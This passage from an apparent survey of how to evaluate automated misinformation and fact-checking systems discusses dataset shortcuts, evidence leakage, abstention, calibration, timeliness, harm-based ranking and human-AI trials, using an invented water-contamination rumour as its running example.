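| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Some publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| "Questionable" sites | 0.43 | 0.23 |

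The classifier performed well on coverage of a new pandemic, probably because established publishers wrote about it much as they wrote about everything else. This doesn't show that it could judge a new claim about the virus, since it could match the labels without any information about such claims. It performed worst when it was trained only on left-leaning and centrist publishers and tested on right-leaning ones. A platform that used such a classifier could penalise outlets for their politics.

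The year articles were published mattered less than the variety of publishers in the training data. A classifier trained on articles from 2020 scored 0.47 on those from 2021 and 0.45 on those from 2022, though only 0.34 on those from 2017. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher of each type in the training data, the gap between scores on familiar and new publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5. Many older datasets contain only a handful of publishers, so a high score on them may reflect little more than the system's ability to tell those publishers apart.

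On a smaller sample, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.52 without special training, compared with 0.41 for the trained classifier. But its written reasoning often referred to familiar publishers, so it too may score lower on unfamiliar sites.

Classifiers also become less effective over time because producers of disinformation adapt until their output is no longer recognised, a process *FakeSpotter* (2026) compares to antibiotic resistance. Simulated rewriting of claims also reduced detectors' F1 scores, by up to 35.6 points in *MPCG* (2025). *FakeSpotter* instead scores a text on 19 general dimensions that do not depend on known claims. These scores may help an analyst decide what to check first, but they cannot establish whether a claim is true.

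### What audits of the datasets found

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 datasets for *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* and examined 45 of them. To look for shortcuts, they gave a simple program only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. It predicted the labels suspiciously well on six of the collections of claims and on six of the nine collections of longer texts. In one dataset, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention a politician are labeled "false".

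The first three digits of a tweet's ID number show roughly when the user posted it. A classifier given only these digits achieved F1 scores above 80% on Twitter15 and Twitter16. A program that uses none of the text can therefore rival a sophisticated detector on these datasets.

Many of the claims also cannot be judged. Nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. Eight experts read samples from 29 datasets, and all eight found at least half the claims impossible to assess without a search. Even with a search, most datasets fell short of the researchers' lenient standard of three-quarters checkable claims.

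Old accuracy scores can be too low as well as too high. Thibault and colleagues had GPT-4 check claims with web search. Where its verdict differed from the label, two experts read its explanation. They judged the reasoning valid in 55 of 100 cases from LIAR-New, a set of claims checked by PolitiFact, and in 38 of 100 from FEVER, a set based on Wikipedia. In one case, the claim was "Vietnam is a place", and GPT-4's explanation for its different verdict was that Vietnam is a country. If a system scores 70% but 55% of its supposed errors are valid answers, its real accuracy is about 86%. That correction is rough, though, because the experts initially agreed on only 60% of the explanations.

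The choice of task is also a problem. *SoK* (2023), a review of 248 papers on detection by machine learning, found that the tasks researchers test are often several steps away from the decisions platforms have to make. For example, a test of whether a tweet resembles the false tweets of 2015 rarely matches a decision a platform faces.

### Checking a claim against evidence

Evidence-based checking became a common research task with *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018). For the task, people wrote 185,445 claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Competing systems had to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" and return the sentences that justified the label.

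A later competition, AVeriTeC, uses evidence from the web and real claims that fact-checkers have investigated. It adds a verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes how a system collects documents, may write questions to help it examine them, and then gives a verdict. A correct verdict counts only if the evidence behind it is good enough.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner of the 2024 competition scored 63%. The best score in 2025 was 33%, on 1,000 previously unseen claims (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). The lower score does not show that systems got worse, because the organisers had changed how they graded evidence and allowed only open models.

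Much of the recent progress comes from letting language models search. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate PolitiFact claims on the site's six-grade scale and scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. Ordinary models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average where it helped. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with it and hardly ever cited a page.

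The models did best, scoring up to 0.90, when DeVerna and colleagues gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The researchers conclude that models reason well enough once they have good information. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time. The models therefore mostly had to find the verdict and repeat it, which is claim matching. Web search had a similar advantage, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim.

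Testing on newer claims reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) turned Community Notes from 2025 that raters had found helpful into 15,992 separate claims about politics and finance, in five languages. They tested models on the 3,578 most recent claims. The scores are macro F1 out of 100.

| Model | Claim and date only | With extra reasoning | With web search |
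|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

A system that called every claim true would score 38.6, so GPT-5-nano was of no use until it could reason or search. An audit found that the labels agreed with independent judgments 90.3% of the time, so Grok's 83.8 may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. Companies have since released stronger models. Scores varied a good deal by language and subject. For example, Grok scored 92.5 on Japanese finance but 77.0 on French finance.

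These claims were recent, but Singh and colleagues ran the tests months after volunteers had written the notes, when the notes and their sources were online. They acknowledge that verification is largely done once a helpful note exists. The results are good evidence that search helps a model reach the same verdict as human checkers after they have published it, but much weaker evidence that it helps a model do so before them.

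### Finding the evidence and then using it

An evidence-based checker can fail because it did not find the right document or because it misjudged one it had. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by testing a small open model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC.

The system first searched small collections that contained little except the relevant evidence. A single search found all the evidence needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself did not reach a verdict on 15 of the 33. It reached a verdict on each of the other 18, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it.

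For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read the right sentence and wrote that it refuted the claim, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Pavlíček and colleagues then made the system search about twenty million Wikipedia passages, or the full archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan further searches did not restore the lost accuracy. Larger models may judge better than this one, but ten models from eight families made the same kinds of error when given identical evidence.

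### When the answer is not yet known

On Tuesday evening in Easterby, the plant has not replied, the hospital has nothing to report and the only documents online are posts that repeat the cousin's claim. The correct output is "not yet known". Pavlíček and colleagues show that a system may also give nearly the same answer because its search missed a document or because it misread one. An analyst needs to know whether the answer is really unknown or the system made a mistake, since she would ring the plant in the first case and search again in the second.

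*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of judging claims by machine while evidence is still emerging. It covers 737 news events from November 2025, with 4,392 claims about them written by a language model. It limits the evidence to what was online three days before each event, on the day, or three days after. Human reviewers decided what the evidence justified at each point. Three days before the event, the right answer was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims.

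| Accuracy | Three days before | On the day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |

Llama gave firm verdicts on most claims that nobody could yet have settled. In the early period, none of the 18 models beat a baseline that gives every claim the same answer, although GPT-5.2 identified some of the claims that the early evidence could settle. Qwen had the best average over all the tests, but a single overall score doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would be the safer choice when a rumour is new.

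*LiveFact* is still easier than Easterby in some ways. Its claims come from news stories, not rumours. The stored evidence consists of page titles, sources and dates. Three days before an event, "ambiguous" often just means that the event has not happened yet. With a real rumour, dozens of posts may appear to confirm the story when they all go back to one person.

Whether a system should give a verdict depends on how confident it is and how harmful errors are. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and "not yet known" scores 0. A verdict that is right with probability p then scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Ordinary accuracy gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for no answer, so it rewards guessing. *CommunityFact* accepts only "true" or "false", so it cannot test whether a model withholds a verdict when it should.

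*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) presents a checker that can abstain. It declined to judge 6 of 95 claims and was right on 87 of the other 89 (97.8%). Those 87 are 91.6% of all the claims, and the strongest rival had higher ordinary accuracy. The sample is very small. Abstaining also leaves the hardest claims to people, which is one reason the developers offer the checker as decision support and not as an automatic fact-checker.

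A verdict on a breaking story also needs a date. A platform that labels a claim "not yet known" on Tuesday evening should check it again when the plant publishes its records. If the platform stored the label without the date, it might still be showing that label a month later.

### Why fact-checkers object to bare verdicts

A fact-checker cannot publish a label such as "false, 93%" because she has to show readers how she knows. She must therefore do the whole check again. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, found that they want explanations that they can replicate and verify and that include what is uncertain or missing. Participants expected a tool to follow the steps a person would take. Some used several tools for the same purpose, perhaps because no single one explained enough to be trusted. Many were sceptical, though some hoped that AI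 would reduce their workload.

Developers have mostly responded by making systems give reasons for their verdicts. Kotonya and Toni (2020) surveyed a range of such methods in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) graded 16 models on their verdicts, the evidence they found, and the quality of their justifications.

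A model's explanation may be fluent but have little to do with its verdict. In the Labor Day case, the model's reasoning contradicted its answer. One way to check whether a verdict depends on the evidence is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) builds on this approach. For example, if a system still calls the Easterby claim false without the plant's records, it did not base its verdict on them.

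The best field test of a system that shows its sources is reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (X. Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran a program that searched the web and X, wrote a note only when it judged the evidence sufficient, and submitted the note to Community Notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026 the program published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings.

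Raters near the political centre scored the program's notes about 10 points higher out of 100 than people's notes. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. Raters also tended to judge the program's language more neutral and its sources better. A smaller share of its notes became visible to everyone (13% against 18%), but X let the program see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often arrived late and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the program's notes had a slightly higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18.

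These ratings measure whether readers found a note helpful, not whether it was correct. A rater who does not open the links may be rewarding a calm tone. The program's advantage was large on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where there are usually authoritative pages to cite, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

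## How to test a system that helps analysts

Readers' ratings show whether a note seems helpful. A newsroom or platform choosing a system also needs to know whether its alerts are correct, whether they arrive while people are still seeing the post, and whether analysts make better decisions with them than they would alone. An accuracy score on a collection of labelled posts does not show any of this. Better tests would draw on how false stories spread and change.

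### Testing on claims the system has not seen

On Twitter15 and Twitter16, dividing posts at random let detectors recognise events from their training data. A tester can avoid the same problem with variants of one claim in four steps:

1. Group the posts by claim, asking whether a single fact-check would settle them all.
2. Choose a cut-off date and train only on posts from before it.
3. Test on claims that first appeared after that date.
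4. Test separately on old claims that came back after it.

One test measures whether the system can find the existing fact-check for a returning claim, and the other whether it can handle a new claim without one. A system that scores 85% on returning claims and 55% on new ones could save fact-checkers from repeating work, but it would be little help with a new claim such as the Easterby rumour on its first evening.

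Deleting near-identical texts does not remove the need to group texts by claim. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of overlap, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. "They turned the chlorine off in Easterby" and "No chlorine in Easterby since Tuesday" share three words out of ten, so their similarity is 0.3. A filter that removes pairs above 0.8 would keep both, and one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

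The evidence also needs a cut-off date. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) estimated when each document in the AVeriTeC collection first appeared. A language model judged 78.2% of claims correctly with documents published by the date of the claim, and 84.4% with all the documents. About half of the difference (3.1 points) came from hindsight, and the rest came from the dated set containing less evidence. In a second collection, where only 4% of the evidence came after the claim, the difference was negligible.

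A model may also remember from its training how a story ended. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and gave the model no evidence. Its accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that it recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy was a poor measure here because always answering "false" would have scored 67.9%. Some claims are impossible to judge without names, which could explain part of the fall. But a model trained before the outcomes were known showed the opposite pattern, which supports memory as the main cause.

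These checks require dates, and Thibault and colleagues found that only a small fraction of misinformation datasets include them. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) reports that most studies that predict how far posts will spread split their data at random. In a small constructed example from the paper, splitting by time instead changed the conclusion.

### Edits, dialects and languages

Test posts should contain the kinds of edits people make, such as shortening the text, dropping a name, updating a month, adding an accusation or translating. The average score over these edits measures performance in ordinary use. The worst-case score uses only the most damaging edit of each claim, which matters if someone running a campaign tries several wordings and keeps the one that escapes detection. In this invented test, two systems each receive four edited versions of two claims.

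| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Finds 3 of 4 | Finds 3 of 4 | 75% | 0% |
| System B | Finds 4 of 4 | Finds 1 of 4 | 63% | 50% |

System A is better against careless retelling, but anyone who tried four wordings could get both claims past it.

A lighter edit can do more damage than a heavier one. Magomere and colleagues use "worst case" for the version with the most changes, but one of their models lost 27.2 points when they negated a claim once and only 14.7 when they negated it twice. A tester should therefore score every edit and take the lowest score for each claim. The test should also include edits that ought to change the result. If the system returns the Easterby fact-check for a post about Westerby and presents it as the answer, it fails, even if it handles typing errors well.

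Averages can also hide poor results for particular groups of speakers. When Magomere and colleagues retrained MPNet, its average loss across four English dialects fell only slightly, from 5.3 points to 4.9. But the loss fell from 7.5 to 4.0 for Jamaican Patois, stayed at 8.5 for Nigerian Pidgin, and rose from 1.3 to 3.2 for Singlish. GPT-4o wrote these dialect versions, so posts by native speakers would be a fairer test.

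Each language and dialect needs its own score, with a margin of error. If a test contains 50 posts in Polish and the system handles 80% of them correctly, the true figure could easily be 11 points higher or lower. Several of the ten fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* wanted to know which languages a tool had been trained on before relying on it, and those working in English in Africa found that tools handled African accents badly.

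### From 100,000 posts to 200 decisions

When misleading posts are rare, as on the median Facebook user's feed, most alerts can be false. If 1% of 100,000 posts are misleading, a system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 900 correct alerts and 4,950 false ones.

| | Misleading | Not misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

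If a system catches 90% of misleading posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, then in a feed of 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them misleading, it would raise 900 correct alerts and 4,950 false ones. Its precision would be about 15%. Its accuracy would be 95%, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. On a test set with 1,000 misleading posts and 1,000 others, the same system would raise 900 correct alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of 95%. Many published tests use roughly balanced sets like this. To reach 50% precision on the feed without missing more posts, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%.

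Suppose an analyst can review 200 items. If she picks them at random from the 5,850 alerts, about 31 will be correct, or 3% of all the misleading posts. A more cautious system that catches 30% of misleading posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others raises 399 alerts, 300 of them correct, so a random 200 would contain about 150 correct ones. The cautious system is about five times as useful to this analyst, although it misses 70% of the misleading posts.

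The first system might catch up if its highest-scoring alerts were much better than the rest. The figure to compare is therefore precision at 200, the share of correct alerts among the first 200 the analyst sees. The right cutoff depends on the team's capacity. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* reports that Full Fact, Britain's largest independent fact-checker, writes at most 10 full fact-checks a day.

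Producing more alerts does not increase the number of people who can review them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that the number of notes submitted on X rose by a factor of 1.59 from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Multiplying 1.59 by 0.65 gives 1.03, so volunteers gave about the same total number of ratings, spread over far more notes.

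### One decision for a whole group

An analyst can cover more posts if one decision applies to every variant of a claim. Suppose the 900 correct alerts in the example belong to 60 claims with 15 posts each, and the 4,950 false alarms fall into 1,650 groups of three. If the analyst reviews 200 of the 1,710 groups at random, she will find about 7 of the 60 claims, which cover 105 misleading posts, compared with 31 when she reviewed posts one by one. Starting with the largest groups would help further, though popular true stories also form large groups.

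Grouping posts also multiplies mistakes. A tester can measure how accurate the grouping is by looking at pairs of posts. Pair precision is the share of pairs within the system's groups in which both posts make the same claim, and pair recall is the share of all same-claim pairs that the system grouped together.

For example, four posts concern chlorine in Easterby and two concern chlorine in Westerby. The system puts the four Easterby posts and one Westerby post in one group and leaves the other Westerby post on its own. The large group contains ten pairs, six of them correct, so the misplaced post lowers pair precision from 100% to 60%. The system found six of the seven same-claim pairs, so pair recall is 86%. If the analyst then labels the whole group, the misplaced Westerby post gets a verdict even though nobody has checked its claim.

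The worst grouping error is to put a denial in the same group as the rumour, because the group's label would then also apply to the correction. Testers should count these errors separately, since a large collection can have a high average score and still contain hundreds of them.

### Confidence and the option to abstain

Evidence is often missing early in a rumour, so a system needs to show how certain it is of each alert. Its confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the alerts it marks as 70% certain are correct, and likewise at every other level. If it marks 100 alerts as 90% certain and 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 points on those alerts. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all alerts, so it can be small even when one group of alerts has a large gap. If the system also marks 300 alerts as 60% certain and 180 are correct, the average gap is only 7.5 points,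 although analysts will rely most on the alerts marked 90%.

Calibration depends on how common misleading posts are. If a developer calibrated the system above on the balanced test set, it could show 95% confidence for alerts that are right 15% of the time on the real feed. The calibration sample needs the same mix of posts as the feed analysts will monitor.

A well-calibrated system can pass cases to a person when its confidence is low, but this only helps if people do better than the system on those cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written for users. They ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority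 vote of several people was right 71.3%. Handing over those cases raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

A tester can plot accuracy against the share of claims that a system answers. A useful system becomes steadily more accurate on the claims it answers as it declines more of them. If accuracy stays flat, the system is declining claims more or less at random.

Analysts also have to be able to use a tool's confidence scores. Several participants in *Show Me the Work* did not understand how tools calculate them, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare 70% would make him more sceptical, but that a reason, such as a key report coming from a scientist with retracted papers, would be "amazing". A practical check is whether analysts spend more time on the alerts that deserve more doubt.

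### Timeliness

A cascade can be over before a careful verdict arrives. Timeliness is the share of a post's eventual views that are still to come when the alert arrives:

timeliness = 1 − (views before the alert / eventual views)

If the cousin's post about the chlorine gets 50,000 views in total and the alert comes after 10,000, timeliness is 80%. If the alert comes the next morning, after 40,000 views, timeliness is 20%. The analyst's work also takes time, so a tester should also calculate timeliness for the moment when her decision takes effect.

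Earlier studies cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that Community Notes became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred, a timeliness of roughly 20%. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. If the rate of new views halves every six hours, 13% of a post's views are still to come after those 17.6 hours, compared with 79% after two hours.

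Systems are usually more accurate when they wait longer before flagging posts, so testers need to weigh accuracy and speed together. Suppose two systems each flag 100 posts, and each post will eventually get 10,000 views. The slower system correctly flags 90 misleading posts with 10% of their views still to come, so analysts can affect 90,000 views. The faster system correctly flags 60 with 70% of their views still to come, so analysts can affect 420,000. The faster system is better by this measure, but analysts would waste 40 reviews instead of 10.

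When a claim has many variants, a test of how early an alert comes should count the views of all of them. An alert that comes after 40,000 of the first post's 50,000 views looks late, but if later variants get another 150,000 views, 80% of the claim's total is still to come. The final total is unknown when the alert comes, and stories return, so testers have to choose a period for counting views in advance, such as 90 days after the first post.

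*Community Notes Across Platforms* shows why the observation period matters. It looked for Bluesky posts that made the same claims as posts with notes on X, and separated the Bluesky posts made after a note was available from earlier ones. It covered Bluesky only from 25 May to 7 June. If a claim's note became visible on the second day, the data included almost no time before the note, so the note would seem to have come in time for nearly every copy. Following each claim for the same length of time before and after its note would avoid this.

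A fall in views after an alert does not prove that the alert caused it, because posts lose views as they age. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) checked its method by repeating the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did. An apparent effect in that hour would have pointed to a fault in the method. Views also rose slightly just after a note appeared, probably because volunteers visit a page that lists newly noted posts, so reviewing a post can add to its views.

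### Ranking by likely harm

When analysts can do only 200 reviews or 10 fact-checks a day, the order of the list determines what they check. *Misinformation as a Harm* (Sehat, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers, for whom judging harm was central to choosing claims, though they typically made those choices ad hoc.

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, offers a more systematic method. He compared false claims that had led to harm with similar ones that had not, in a set of 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, and reduced the differences to three questions:

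1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantially false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it?

How many people must believe a falsehood before it does harm depends on the harm. One believer with a rifle was enough at the Pizzagate restaurant, but a boycott that damages a large company needs thousands. Some falsehoods can do harm even when nobody believes them, such as a false story that tempts people to click on a link that installs a virus. CAMRI, the University of Westminster's media research institute, reports in *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* that three fact-checking organisations in Europe and Africa tried the model in 2024.

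Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* applied the model to 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content from January 2025 to March 2026. It rated 94 of them as substantively false or misleading, but only 46 as able to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. Under the model, a narrowly inaccurate claim cannot count as harmful, so all 46 were among the 94, and the other 48 had little or no potential for harm. A queue sorted only by how likely a post is to be false could therefore waste about half of the analysts' time.

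The report does not show that the ranking predicts harm. Its 112 items are a selection and not a random sample, and the harm ratings are forecasts. Cunliffe-Jones himself says that researchers still need to compare the model's forecasts with what happened afterwards, and that it is hard to get different people to apply it consistently. The model also relies on a finished fact-check, but an alert usually has to come before one. A system would have to estimate the answer to each question, for example like this:

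priority = probability that the claim is false × harm if people believe it × views still to come

| Invented claim | Probability false | Harm (0 to 10) | Views to come | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Easterby's boil-water notice is over" | 0.5 | 8 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| "The mayor filled his pool with our water" | 0.9 | 1 | 60,000 | 54,000 |
| "The council switched off our chlorine" | 0.7 | 4 | 5,000 | 14,000 |

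A list sorted by falsity or by views would put the claim about the mayor first, but the claim about the notice could make people ill. The harm score is the least reliable number in the table, so testers should have several people assign it independently and report how closely they agree.

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2024) treats the choice of claims as a search problem, which suggests measuring how many of the most serious cases the system puts in front of analysts. Assessors who have not seen the system's ranking pick out those cases afterwards, and the tester counts how many were among the first 200 in the ranking. If 15 of 20 such cases were, the system found 75%.

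Assessors' judgements of which claims deserve checking may depend on whom they have in mind. *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023) describes research on COVID-19 claims in which these judgements varied substantially depending on whether assessors were asked about society at large, fact-checkers or vulnerable communities. Multiplying a claim's score by its views also lowers the ranking of claims that circulate in a small language community, even if most of its members see them. Counting the serious cases found in each community would reveal this bias.

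### Analysts alone, the system alone and both

A trial with users needs three arms: analysts with their usual tools, the system by itself, and analysts who use the system. All three should judge the same claims. Without the system-only arm, researchers could credit teamwork for an improvement that the system would have achieved alone.

*CANDY* (2025) made this comparison with Chinese claims. On claims from after 2023, a language model alone was right 71% of the time. People who used the model were right 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the group, and 77% to 87% if they also searched the web. On older claims, the model alone was right 78% of the time and people added less, which is a reason to run user trials on recent claims.

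The experiments at Google DeepMind went further and varied what people saw.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people's majority vote | 89.3% |
| The same, but people also saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% |

The overall gains are small because people judged only 280 of the sentences in the last two rows. On those 280, individuals who saw search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%), with no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

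A tester can measure this over-reliance as the difference between analysts' accuracy with and without the system on the cases that the system gets wrong. If analysts alone are right on about 80% of those cases and analysts with the system on about 55%, the system lowers their accuracy by 25 points. The test must include enough errors, because a system that is right 90% of the time makes only about 20 mistakes in 200 claims, too few for a reliable figure. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) fixed the share of correct AI answers at 70% for this kind of comparison. Participants who received support from a language model trusted the answers more, and caught fewer of the wrong ones, than participants who received the source document.

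Over-reliance may change with practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with the same pool of people, the accuracy of individuals without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The participants were paid online workers rather than fact-checkers, but professionals may resemble the practised group more than the beginners. A trial in the first week is therefore weak evidence of a tool's effect after six months.

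Another option is to hide the system's verdict until the analyst has given hers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. The simulation used more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, two of them about deepfakes and false headlines. The method beat showing people the AI's advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which is a lot of extra work for a small newsroom.

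The method also depends on how often the AI is right. It was about 10 points better than giving advice when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, so it is better overall only if the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases. The AI was right 77% of the time in the datasets, but it would be right 15% of the time in the queue of 5,850 alerts above. The method therefore suits a mixed set of claims better than a list of claims that the system has already flagged.

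### Speed and the explanations fact-checkers ask for

There is much less evidence about speed, and *Show Me the Work* notes that comprehensive evaluations of fact-checking tools are sparse. Asking analysts whether a tool saved them time is unreliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points. The paper recommends recording actual times with and without the tool, and having someone audit the finished work without knowing whether the tool was used.

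Its own experiment shows why the audit matters, although the reviewers were copies of a language model, not people. They checked drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the researchers told them the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. No wrong figures reached the client when the reviewers knew the true rate. The careless reviews saved 21 minutes each but led to an average of 135 minutes of later repairs, based on the repair time the researchers assigned to each error.

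The same calculation applies to a newsroom. If a tool saves 10 minutes per claim but leads to one extra wrong verdict in every 50 claims, and each correction takes eight hours, corrections take an average of 9.6 minutes per claim and the tool saves almost no time. This calculation doesn't include the damage to the newsroom's reputation.

Speed also depends on which cases reach people. Jain and colleagues' participants made about 25 judgments an hour on the full set of sentences, but about 14 an hour in later experiments that used only sentences the AI was less sure about. At the slower rate, 200 judgments take about 14 hours. Most participants in the later experiments also had the AI's output to read, so harder cases may not explain the whole difference. Still, a system that handles the easy cases will leave analysts with slower ones, and a manager who expects the old rate may think the tool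 has failed.

The fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* wanted to see which sources a system had searched, which terms it had used, and why it had chosen some pieces of evidence over others. One had received a 20-page academic paper explaining a tool and doubted that any journalist would understand it. For audio and video, the fact-checkers wanted the tool to mark the second or frame where something looked wrong, so they could show it to readers.

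A tester can give analysts the system's explanation, ask them to reach the verdict by following its links and search terms, and record how many succeed and how long they take. An explanation fails immediately if a page it cites doesn't contain the sentence it quotes. The participants should be professionals, because *Show Me the Work* cites a study in which written explanations helped lay people detect disinformation but did not help journalists.

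### Wrongly flagged speech, even-handedness and appeals

Systems easily confuse corrections, jokes and questions with the rumour they discuss, and an overall false alarm rate can hide this. Suppose that 2,000 of the example's 99,000 non-misleading posts are corrections, and that the system wrongly flags 30% of them but only 4.5% of the other 97,000. It flags 600 corrections and 4,365 other posts, so its overall false alarm rate is still about 5%. A platform that removed every flagged post would remove 30% of the corrections along with posts spreading the rumour.

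Testers should report separately how often the system wrongly flags corrections, satire, questions, personal experiences and ordinary posts on sensitive topics. In one dataset that Thibault and colleagues examined, words such as "vaccines" and "pfizer" consistently went with the label "false", so a classifier trained on it may flag a post about a vaccination appointment.

Wrong labels also affect readers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in headlines from 1 to 5 before and after questioning an AI chatbot about them. Trust fell by about 0.8 points when the chatbot correctly called a false headline false, and by about 1 point when it wrongly called a true headline false. If labels on posts had the same effect, automatically labeling all 5,850 alerts would lower trust in true posts by a total of about 4,950 points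 and in misleading posts by about 720. The real effect would be weaker, because most people glance at a label and do not question a chatbot about it.

Abstaining can also lower trust. When the chatbot answered "unverifiable" about true headlines, trust fell by 0.63 points in one experiment but rose by 0.19 in the other. A platform that shows "not yet known" to the public should test how readers respond to it.

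A test of political even-handedness should compare error rates across groups, meaning the share of accurate posts the system wrongly flags and the share of misleading posts it misses. Flag totals can differ even when the system treats both groups identically. Suppose it reviews 50,000 posts from each of two political groups, and 2% of the first group's posts and 1% of the second's are misleading. If it catches 90% of misleading posts and wrongly flags 5% of accurate ones in both groups, it will flag 3,350 posts from the first and 2,925 from the second. Conversely, a system that wrongly flags 3% of accurate posts on the left and 7% on the right fails the test, even if the totals match.

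Labels for individual claims, from assessors with different politics, are better for testing political bias than ratings of whole sites. An easy additional test is to score two versions of an invented claim that differ only in the party named, such as "The Democratic mayor turned off the chlorine" and "The Republican mayor turned off the chlorine". The evidence is the same for both, so they should get the same score.

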